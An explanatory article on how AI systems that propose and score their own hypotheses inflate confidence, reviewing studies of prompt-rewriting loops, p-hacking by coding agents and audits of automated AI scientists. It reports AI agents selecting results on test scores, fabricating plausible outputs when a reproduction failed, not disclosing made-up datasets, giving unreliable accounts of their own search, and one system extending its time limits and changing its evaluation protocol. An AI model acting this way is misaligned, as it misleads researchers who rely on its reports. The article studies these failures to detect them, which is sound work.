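# Confidence inflation when an AI system proposes and then evaluates its own hypotheses

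## Why the best-looking hypothesis looks better than it is

Confidence inflation means reporting a result with more confidence than the evidence supports. AI systems are prone to it when they produce many hypotheses, score them and report the best one. The hypothesis may be a scientific claim, an answer to a mathematics problem, a statistical analysis of a dataset or a change to the system's own instructions. In each case, the winning score tends to be higher than the hypothesis deserves, even if every score was computed correctly. Part of the excess comes from luck, and the rest from errors that the hypothesis and its evaluation share.

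### The propose-and-evaluate loop

A model or agent, called the proposer, generates a set of candidate hypotheses. A judge scores them, and the system keeps and reports the one with the highest score. Many systems then repeat the process with the winner as the new starting point. The judge may be the proposer itself, a second model, a test set with known answers, a program or a person.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, built a small loop of this kind, in which Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores every version on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also set aside 600 held-out items per task, which influenced neither the proposals nor the choice among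 them.

Selection is any step, deliberate or not, in which results already seen influence which candidate is kept. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that studies how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent looks at teenagers and at adults, sees a larger effect among teenagers, and reports on teenagers. Even if it carries out that analysis correctly and describes it accurately, the reported evidence will be too strong, because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it.

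Defining "too strong" precisely takes a few terms from statistics. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at most 0.05, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from its own average over repeated samples. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, often about two standard errors on each side. Its coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

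These percentages hold for a question that the analyst chose before seeing the data. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), Fithian, Sun and Taylor separate choosing a question from answering it, and point out that most statistical methods assume the data did not influence the choice. In a propose-and-evaluate loop, the data nearly always influence which hypothesis gets tested.

### What goes into a score

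It helps to write the score of candidate $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$s_i = \theta_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The first part, $\theta_i$, is the candidate's true value. The last, $\varepsilon_i$, is random noise from the test items the judge happened to use, or from the model happening to give a good answer on this run. The middle term, $b_i$, is shared error, a mistake that proposer and judge both make. Suppose a language model has picked up a false rule of algebra. It writes a derivation that depends on the rule, and when a user asks it to grade the derivation, it marks the false step as correct. Regrading the derivation a thousand times would give about the same mark.

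Choosing the highest score favours candidates for which both error terms are large. Suppose candidate A is truly two points better than candidate B. B can win only if its errors together exceed A's by more than two points, so every win by B comes with errors that flatter it relative to A. If the two are equally good, the errors decide everything. The errors may well average zero over all candidates, but over the winners their average is positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. (An error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount has no effect on who wins. Hu and Tang use the words "shared error" for an error common to all the candidates of one round, which is a different thing from $b_i$.)

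The two terms need different remedies. Using more test items reduces the noise, since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Rescoring the winner on fresh items gives it a new draw of noise that played no part in its selection. Neither step changes $b_i$, because the same judge will make the same mistake on the new items. Reducing $b_i$ requires a judge that does not make that mistake.

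### Sixteen equal candidates

Suppose a question-answering model gets 60% of questions right with any of sixteen candidate instructions. The judge is an answer key, which scores each candidate on a different set of 100 questions. The scores are roughly normally distributed around 60%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. The expected maximum of sixteen standard normal draws is 1.77, so the expected best score is $60 + 1.77 \times 4.9$, or about 68.7%. The winner scored highest only by luck, so its expected score on fresh questions is still 60%.

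An ordinary 95% interval computed from only the winner's 100 answers misses the true value in about 33% of runs, instead of the intended 5%. With 400 questions per candidate, the expected best score drops to 64.3%.

If a judge that shares some of the proposer's mistakes replaces the answer key, and the shared error varies between candidates as much as the noise does, with a spread of 4.9 points, the expected best score rises to about 72%. When the same judge rescores the winner on a very large set of new questions, the noise disappears and the score settles at about 66%. This looks like a careful replication with a very small standard error, but the score is still six points too high.

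Hu and Tang's experiments show the part of this inflation that comes from noise in a working system, because their judge is an answer key. When the selection set had 16 items, the instruction that survived to the end of a run scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on held-out items, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements on the instruction they competed with, so most rewrites could win only by luck.

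The best evidence for the other half comes from research outside language models. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms that assign refugees to cities to raise employment. These algorithms use past data to predict whether each person would find work in each city, then pick the assignment with the best predictions. Researchers also often use predictions to estimate the benefit, because they can't observe how a refugee would have fared elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues simulated a population in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

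A natural defence is to train one predictive model to choose the assignment and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. This solves the problem of noise. But Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the two models have errors in the same direction, for instance because both shrink their estimates towards zero where data are sparse. In these examples the spurious gain remains despite the split and can be arbitrarily large. The simulation shows that a large and stable estimated gain is compatible with no gain at all, though it does not prove that real refugee programmes achieve nothing. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, all but two had relied on this kind of evaluation.

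### Twenty true null hypotheses

The same arithmetic applies when candidates are scored by p-value and the smallest is best. Suppose an agent runs twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level, and the null hypothesis is true in all of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all twenty do is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent that reports only its most significant result will therefore report a false finding in about 64% of runs.

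*Data snooping*, a set of Stanford course notes, simulates 100 datasets, each with 40 variables that have no relation to the outcome. The smallest p-value falls below 5% in 83 of the datasets, close to the 87% that would be expected if the 40 tests were independent.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate distorts its score more when the candidates are closer in true merit. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this selection 2,000 times at each of three strengths of real effect and put an ordinary 90% interval around the winner each time. When no candidate had any effect, the interval contained the winner's true value in fewer than 1% of datasets. It did so in 78% with medium effects and in 89% with strong effects, close to the intended 90%. A candidate that is far better than the rest wins on merit nearly every time, so its score needs little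 correction. However, a reader who sees only the winning score cannot tell which of these situations produced it.

### An old warning

Economists and statisticians knew of this problem long before AI systems could propose and test hypotheses. Economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1949 paper *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* listed four difficulties that called for new statistical theory. One was that when the same data influence the choice of a model and are used to estimate it, the calculated sampling variances no longer directly indicate how reliable the estimates are. Neufeld and colleagues quote another remark he made that year: "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses". Koopmans added that researchers do this knowing that it affects how far they can trust the test.

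The statistician John Tukey objected in 1969 to one possible answer, testing only hypotheses written down in advance. He argued that new knowledge comes from exploration, and that without it scientists would have nothing to confirm: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" His objection applies equally to AI systems, which are used in large part because they can search widely. It does not address how to account for the search afterwards.

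By 1992, programs were doing the search. They tried many combinations of variables, kept one that fit well, and printed the usual statistics as if there had been no search. In *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, Leo Breiman called this "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". In one of the article's examples, no variable has any real effect, yet a standard criterion keeps 16% of them on average. Its estimate of the chosen model's error is also negative on average, although the true error can never be below zero. The Stanford notes repeat the exercise on pure noise, using a procedure that adds variables one at a time. About half of the p-values in the resulting models were below 5%.

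### What AI changes

The first change is that testing many candidates now costs little. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four contested questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, along with real data on each. Every agent fitted 100 candidate analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the study's 160 runs produced 16,000 analyses for roughly $270. In the example above, going from sixteen equally good candidates to a thousand would raise the expected best score from 68.7% to about 76%.

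Readers also see very little of the search. Miao and colleagues assigned each agent a prior belief about its question, and agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On the immigration question, this happened even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Yet 86% of the reported analyses passed a methodological review by another AI model, and most of the human experts who reviewed a sample of 40 found no major error in 31 of them. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published article gives, and each analysis was defensible on its own. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a related problem in research that uses a language model as its instrument. A researcher can reword the prompt, adjust the settings and rerun the model until a significant result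 appears. Preregistration, which means committing to an analysis plan before seeing results, offers little protection here because anyone can try a released model before writing the plan.

Confidence can also be inflated when one model both proposes and evaluates hypotheses, because the same bias can affect both steps. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study proposed the analyses and also decided which one to report. In the study's logs, two agents obtained almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent assigned an anti-immigration belief took it as evidence of an effect, while the agent assigned a pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and went on to fit other models. Whatever inclined each agent towards certain analyses also inclined it to rate their results highly, and more survey data would not have corrected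 this shared error. Assigned beliefs make the pattern easy to see and may exaggerate it, but a model also has habits that nobody assigned, and these are harder to spot.

The last change makes the inflation easier to study, because a researcher can reset an AI agent and run it again from the same prompt, while a human analyst cannot forget a dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its outcomes, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the model, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. When the researchers ran the agents' finished programs on newly simulated datasets, the programs found significant effects in only 4.1 to 5.9% of them, close to the 5% expected from a sound test when there is no effect. So the individual tests were fine, and the inflation came from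 choosing among them. The researchers also saw this selection directly when they reran one of the agents on random subsets of its data. The agent picked its original analysis again in 10% of reruns where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had the first time, but in only 0.3% of the others.

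## Finding out what was tried before the result was reported

How much luck contributed to a winning score depends on how many candidates the system tried, how it chose among them and what it had already seen when it chose. A final report usually omits most of this, so anyone assessing the result has to reconstruct the search first. The person running the system can do this easily by logging everything, but an outsider has to ask for the log.

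### What to record

A good record lets someone else retrace the search and see each point at which a result could have influenced the next step. It should include:

- every candidate, including those that the system abandoned or whose code crashed
- every score that the proposer, the judge or a person saw, and when they saw it
- the exact prompts, model versions and settings, with earlier wordings and every rerun
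- discarded analyses, and the reason for dropping them
- the rule for stopping the search, and the date someone wrote it down
- the data and results that each step could read

Memory is a poor substitute for a record of what was tried. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent. On four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments for those decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

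An agent's own report that it limited its search is not reliable either. One agent that Gunsilius and colleagues tested, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to limit its search but still reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the analysis was significant as when it was not.

### Why the number of tests is not the number of looks

A look is any occasion on which a result could have changed what happened next. Reports give the number of tests, which can be very different from the number of looks.

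*p-hacking-skills* is an open-source tool for studying p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting only that one. It includes a simulated dataset in which the treatment has no effect, and which a researcher could defensibly analyse in 25,920 ways. One of its search procedures starts from a preregistered analysis, improves one choice at a time, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. It reached significance in 64% of searches on data with no effect, after about 25 analyses. Another procedure, which tried up to 60 analyses in random order, reached significance in 68% of searches. In both cases the write-up could truthfully present a single test. The record should therefore include how the search chose each analysis and when it stopped, as well as the number of analyses tried.

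Rerunning the same analysis also gives a researcher more results to choose from. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave language models the same data analysis task 480 times, ten times for each combination of model, prompting strategy and randomness setting. The results varied considerably even when all three were held constant. A researcher who runs an agent five times and keeps the most interesting run has therefore chosen among five results, though the log they kept contains only one. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) raises the same objection to published examples of AI reasoning, which may exaggerate what models can do if nobody reports the failed attempts.

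When a language model is the measuring instrument, rewording the prompt is another way to retry the analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and found that choices such as the model and the prompt could reverse a study's statistical conclusion. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* put American election-survey questions to six models. The framing of a gun-control question explained about 2.5 times as much of the variation in answers as the choice of model.

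A written plan doesn't settle the count. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did this 20 times. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 analyses per run, but it carried out 53 on average. Codex kept to its plans on average, though single runs ranged from 2 analyses to 58. (Human teams on the same question also ran more than they had planned, by a factor of about 1.8.)

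A raw count of analyses can also overstate how much an agent searched. About a third of Claude Code's analyses matched another on all 174 choices that Alizadeh and colleagues coded, mostly because the agent kept repeating checks on one preferred analysis. The count can understate the search when an agent plots the data, notices something odd among teenagers and then runs a single test, because the agent chose that test based on what it saw in the data.

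### An audit of two AI scientists

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If test scores influence which version gets reported, the test data has become part of the validation data.

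Both systems contain an internal judge that picks the most promising of the experiments run so far. To find out what drives its choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from each system and took five candidates from each project whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. The judge chose from each version ten times per project, for 200 trials per system per version. If it ignored test scores, its choices would be the same in both versions.

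| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Cramér's V measures how strongly the choice depended on the condition, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. It was 0.39 for Agent Laboratory and 0.66 for The AI Scientist v2. Neither system had been told to favour good test results, but letting their judges see the test scores was enough to influence the choice.

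These numbers measure how much the judges relied on test scores, not how much the reported results were inflated. With five equally good candidates at 80% accuracy, picking the best score on the audit's 10,000 test items would raise the reported accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. With 100 test items, it could raise it by nearly five points.

Luo and colleagues looked for three other faults, using an invented pattern-recognition task that the models could not have met in training.

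The systems had to choose four benchmarks out of twenty. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but when the prompt included the best known score for each benchmark, easy ones rose from 18% to 47% of its choices.

Neither system trained on test data, but both sometimes used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset, and they did not always say so in their papers. Luo and colleagues had scrambled enough labels to limit legitimate accuracy to 70 or 80%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97 to 100% in four of its 20 runs.

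Agent Laboratory's choice between two metrics depended on which one the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted its own metrics. Neither system showed signs of favoring the metric that made its results look better.

To test whether a reviewer could have noticed these faults, Luo and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selection on test scores, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects with or without the logs and code.

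Automated reviewers have improved since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors such reviewers catch in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models caught around 30%, and in July 2026 one model caught 99% on papers with a single error. The 74% is therefore out of date as a measure of what a model can find in a log, but a better reviewer still can't find a discarded run that nobody logged.

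### How the prompt changes the search

The two AI scientists selected on test scores without any encouragement. Users can also push an agent towards a result, sometimes without meaning to.

Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Over 640 sessions, they varied how the prompt described the research and how hard it pressed for significance. According to Balani and Panda's (2026) summary in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable both under ordinary prompts and when the prompt asked outright for a significant result, which the agents refused to produce, calling it scientific misconduct.

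Both agents complied when the prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They were asked to find an upper bound on the estimate by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result. The agents wrote programs that looped through combinations of technical choices and ranked the results by significance. The more choices a study's design left open, the more the estimate grew. An agent can respond honestly to such a prompt without refusing. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills* recommends computing the upper bound, labelling it as the maximum of a search, and reporting the search with it.

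Alizadeh and colleagues tried two ways of influencing their agents through the prompt. In one condition, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed which methods the agents used but barely changed their average estimates. In the other, they told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 3 to 5 out of 20 for Codex, but from 2 to 18 out of 20 for Claude Code.

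Claude Code's estimates hardly differed between the two prompts, but how it drew conclusions from them did, so a reader who checked every regression would have found little wrong. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had written in advance, for instance that at least four of six effects had to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 2 of 20 did. Of the 12 runs whose plans contained no rule, at least 10 concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

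Asher and colleagues' agents refused a direct request for significance, while Claude Code accepted an instruction to pick favourable results. This may be because the instruction mentioned "analytically defensible approaches", which is closer to the wording that got past the refusals, or because the model was newer. The weak effect of an assigned belief is also surprising. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their agents with human teams that had studied the same data, and the teams opposed to immigration had found slightly more negative effects on average than neutral teams. The agents showed no such shift, and their verdicts changed little (from 2 to 5 runs out of 20 for Claude Code, and from 3 to 4 for Codex). But with only 20 runs per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate shift.

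An agent's freedom probably matters more than the pressure it is under. Asher and colleagues' agents were steady when given a set question. When Gunsilius and colleagues let agents look for any compelling finding, false findings were common, and the agents' own corrections for multiple tests did not fix this.

Balani and Panda's experiment removed that freedom by giving a model a fixed table of results to interpret. They collected 480 responses under four instructions, and another model compared each response with the correct interpretation. Only five responses made a result look better than it was, even though a quarter of the prompts were instructions to make the most persuasive positive case. When the results came from a study too small to detect an effect, a prompt to look for significance led to errors in all 30 responses, but in most of them the model concluded that there was no effect,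 which the data could not establish.

They also found that the model dismissed a real and highly significant effect in 29 of 30 responses when told to be "brutally critical", but never did so under a neutral prompt. Using a harsh reviewer to offset a hidden search therefore risks rejecting real effects.

Pressure can also lead an agent to invent results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), prompts that framed the task around the expected results cut the share of tasks that Codex failed to execute from 17.8% to 0.5%. But when a reproduction was impossible, both agents in the study stopped reporting this and used numbers in the published paper to produce plausible outputs. A record should therefore link each reported number to the run that produced it.

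### Preregistration for agents

A researcher can prevent a search, rather than reconstruct it later, by putting the whole analysis in the prompt before anyone, human or model, has looked at the data. The prompt would specify the hypothesis, outcome, sample, exclusions, statistical test and number of runs. Alizadeh and colleagues' results suggest also including the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates. The prompt then has to stay fixed, because rewriting it after reading the output moves the selection from the agent to the researcher. Agents do not always keep to their plans, so someone also has to compare the plan with the log.

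An ordinary preregistered plan offers little protection when the research instrument is a language model that has already been released. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, then preregister it with a precise definition of which future models are eligible. They then run the analysis that counts on the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody could have tuned the prompt against it.

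Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when the true figure was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days of food diaries had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a successful hack if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction. On the next model, 73.9% of hacks failed on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also followed their own protocol, preregistering in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of seven combinations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one.

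The diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would pass the three-point threshold about 31% of the time, so the next model would block about 69% of hacks even if they had all succeeded by luck. The peer review task is better evidence because its hacks were real misclassifications.

The protocol also replaces only the model and keeps the same texts, so any quirk in that sample remains, as does any mistake that the old and new models share. When Thomas and colleagues limited the eligible models to a single company's, the blocking rate was lower in some cases, though still at least 50%. Researchers who need results now or want to study one particular model can't use the method.

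The larger drawback of any complete plan is that an agent restricted to a fixed analysis cannot notice when the data suggest a better question, and people often use agents to find such questions. Gunsilius and colleagues reject full prespecification as a general solution for this reason.

One compromise is to let the agent explore within limits, log everything, and test the result on data it has not used. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) tried this on combining economic forecasts. Three separate searches each found a rule that beat existing methods on the original data. On data from 2017 to 2025, which the searches had not used, two of the three rules still beat the standard benchmarks.

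### Signs of a hidden search

Any of these is a good reason to ask for the full log:

- The report presents one result and gives no number of candidates, reruns or earlier prompts.
- The plan has no date, or its date is later than the first time the agent opened the data.
- The log contains many more analyses than the plan, or the report contains numbers that no logged run produced.
- The step that picked the winner could read the test scores.
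- The sample, metric or evaluation procedure differs from the one in the instructions. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an earlier system that extended its own time limits and another that changed its evaluation protocol in some runs. Neither change was apparent from the reported numbers.
- The score is higher than the noise in the data should allow.
- Nobody wrote down in advance what would count as support for the hypothesis.
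- The prompt asked for a compelling finding, an upper bound or the results that best fit a hypothesis.
- The only reassurance is a handful of robustness checks that the same agent chose. By one estimate, reported in *editorial screening when science is cheap*, coding agents have made searching through analyses about 170 times cheaper, so finding a few checks that pass is no longer much of a hurdle.

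## Estimating how much the winner's score is inflated

Once a log shows what a system tried, we can estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. The calculation needs the number of candidates, the spread of their true values and the noise in their scores.

### The overstatement formula

Suppose a system produces $K$ candidates whose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and measuring each one adds independent noise with standard deviation $e$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured values have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. On average, the highest measured value is $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the candidates' mean, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred.

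Some of that lead is real. The reliability of the scores, $h^2$, is the share of the variance in measured values that comes from true differences. It is also the slope of the line that best predicts true values from measured ones, so a candidate that measures ten points above the mean is truly $10h^2$ points above it on average. The rest of the lead is overstatement:

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

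If four candidates have a true spread of 2 points and the noise is 6 points, their measured values have a spread of $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3 points, and the winner's expected measured lead is about 6.5 points. Since $h^2$ is $4/40$, or 0.1, the winner's expected true lead is about 0.65 points, and the other 5.9 points are luck. If the candidates are all equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the whole lead is luck, as with the sixteen equal instructions in the earlier example.

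| Candidates | Noise (points) | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The second and third rows require the same amount of scoring. One has four times as many candidates as the first row, and the other has four candidates scored on four times as many items, which halves the noise. In both, the winner is truly about 1.1 points above average, but its measured lead is 11.2 points with more candidates and 3.7 with more items.

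These leads are relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than whatever the winner would replace. If the average rewrite of an instruction is 5 points worse than the original, the winner in the first row will look 1.5 points better than the original but will actually be 4.3 points worse.

The log usually contains enough data to estimate both spreads. When a judge scores two instructions on the same $n$ items, only the items on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference between their scores. If the two instructions differ in correctness on 6% of items, the noise in the difference is about $\sqrt{0.06/n}$, or 6 points with 16 items. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the candidates' measured values gives an estimate of $s^2$. Hu and Tang tested this approach by choosing winners on one part of their held-out data and rescoring them on the rest.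 Across nine settings, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by 0.06 on average, and by about half that when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed distribution of effects. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real.

This estimate is wrong when the judge shares the proposer's mistakes, because the subtraction doesn't remove them and they are mistaken for merit. If these shared mistakes vary between candidates by 3 points in the example above, we would estimate from the log that the winner of four is truly 1.9 points above average, when the right figure is 0.6.

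### When the formula needs changing

Candidates often share some of their error. If the current instruction happened to do badly on the selection set, every proposed replacement looks better by the same amount. This shared error does not affect which candidate wins, so the formula should include only the noise specific to each candidate. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate, and the rest was shared by all candidates in that round. Halving the noise variance in the example reduces the expected overstatement from 5.9 to about 4 points. The shared error averages zero across fresh selection sets, but it makes any single reported gain less certain, here by about 4 points in either direction.

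Many loops accept a winner only if it beats the current version, which increases the overstatement of accepted changes. Suppose a single candidate is truly 6 points worse than the current version, and its score has noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The score is right on average, but the loop accepts the candidate only when noise adds more than 6 points. This happens 16% of the time, and the noise then adds 9.2 points on average, so a true loss of 6 points is logged as a gain of about 3. Over many such decisions, a loop can report steady progress while getting worse.

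Reusing the selection set has a less predictable effect. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score as long as the loop uses the same items. Later candidates have to beat that score, so a lucky winner can block real improvements as well as false ones. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The inflation also builds up. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was too high by 7.6 points on average in the first three rounds and by 13.6 points after the tenth.

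The formula therefore works best at the start of a loop. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, Hu and Tang predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, using effects measured in earlier pilot runs, and observed 9.1. The averages matched closely, but there were large errors in both directions in individual settings, with 5.9 points predicted and 1.9 observed in one, and 7.0 predicted and 12.9 observed in another. For changes accepted later, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, about half of what the formula gives for a fresh selection set. This is consistent with lock-in, although the experiment could not isolate the cause.

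Drawing new items each round would stop the luck from carrying over, but it would also remove the accidental barrier to bad changes. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the loops accepted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because Hu and Tang ran only three loops of each kind.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

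Hu and Tang preregistered their main study, which used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They ran eight loops at each selection-set size for each of four combinations of model and task. The proposer saw failures from a separate pool of questions, so enlarging the selection set improved the evaluation without giving the proposer more information.

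The clearest result was that inflation was lower with 256 selection items than with 16. The difference was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. The small selection set was also misleading in Banking77, where the loops' own scores with 16 items rose by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

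A larger selection set did not always lead to better instructions. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points at any set size.

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already competent. In the four planned runs per task, the average reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. As a system matures, real improvements become rarer but the noise stays the same, so its reported gains deserve less trust.

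### Two prompt optimisers

Developers also use ready-made tools such as GEPA and MIPROv2 to improve prompts. GEPA uses a language model to reflect on failures and write new instructions, then returns the instructions with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both tools with 16 or 256 validation items and compared the gain on those items with the gain on 600 held-out ones. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points.

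| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
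| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With GEPA, the larger validation set made the reported scores far more accurate but did not improve the instructions. Scoring each candidate instruction on 256 items left less of the budget for search. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, GEPA collected 9 candidates with 256 items, compared with 91 with 16 items. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both conditions, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

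The formula predicted how the overstatement changed with the number of items and candidates, but not its exact size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA also uses the validation set to decide which instructions enter its pool. This doesn't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which were measured on separate test sets.

### Stricter acceptance rules

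One response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Under the formula's assumptions, the best rule for a single decision is to accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $\mu$ is the average true gain of a proposed change. If the average rewrite in the first example is 5 points worse than the original, the threshold is 45 points, so the loop should accept almost no rewrites. Cutting the noise to 1.5 points, which requires sixteen times as many items, lowers the threshold to 2.8 points.

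Hu and Tang tried a rule of this kind, with $\mu$ and $s$ taken from pilot runs. They also tried a significance test, and a rule of picking the winner on half of the selection set and accepting it only if it also did better on the other half. Stricter acceptance helped for single decisions on 16 fresh items. Accepting every apparent improvement lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28.

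Over whole runs with 16 items, however, no rule reliably beat accepting every change that looked better. The pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points behind and the two-halves rule 1.6 points behind, though chance could explain either difference. The significance test clearly did worse on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted three changes in sixteen runs, so it blocked good rewrites as well as bad ones. PACE, a test designed for repeated decisions, has a similar difficulty with so few items. Stricter rules may add little in a loop that reuses its selection set because lock-in already makes acceptance harder.

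### Benchmarks and leaderboards

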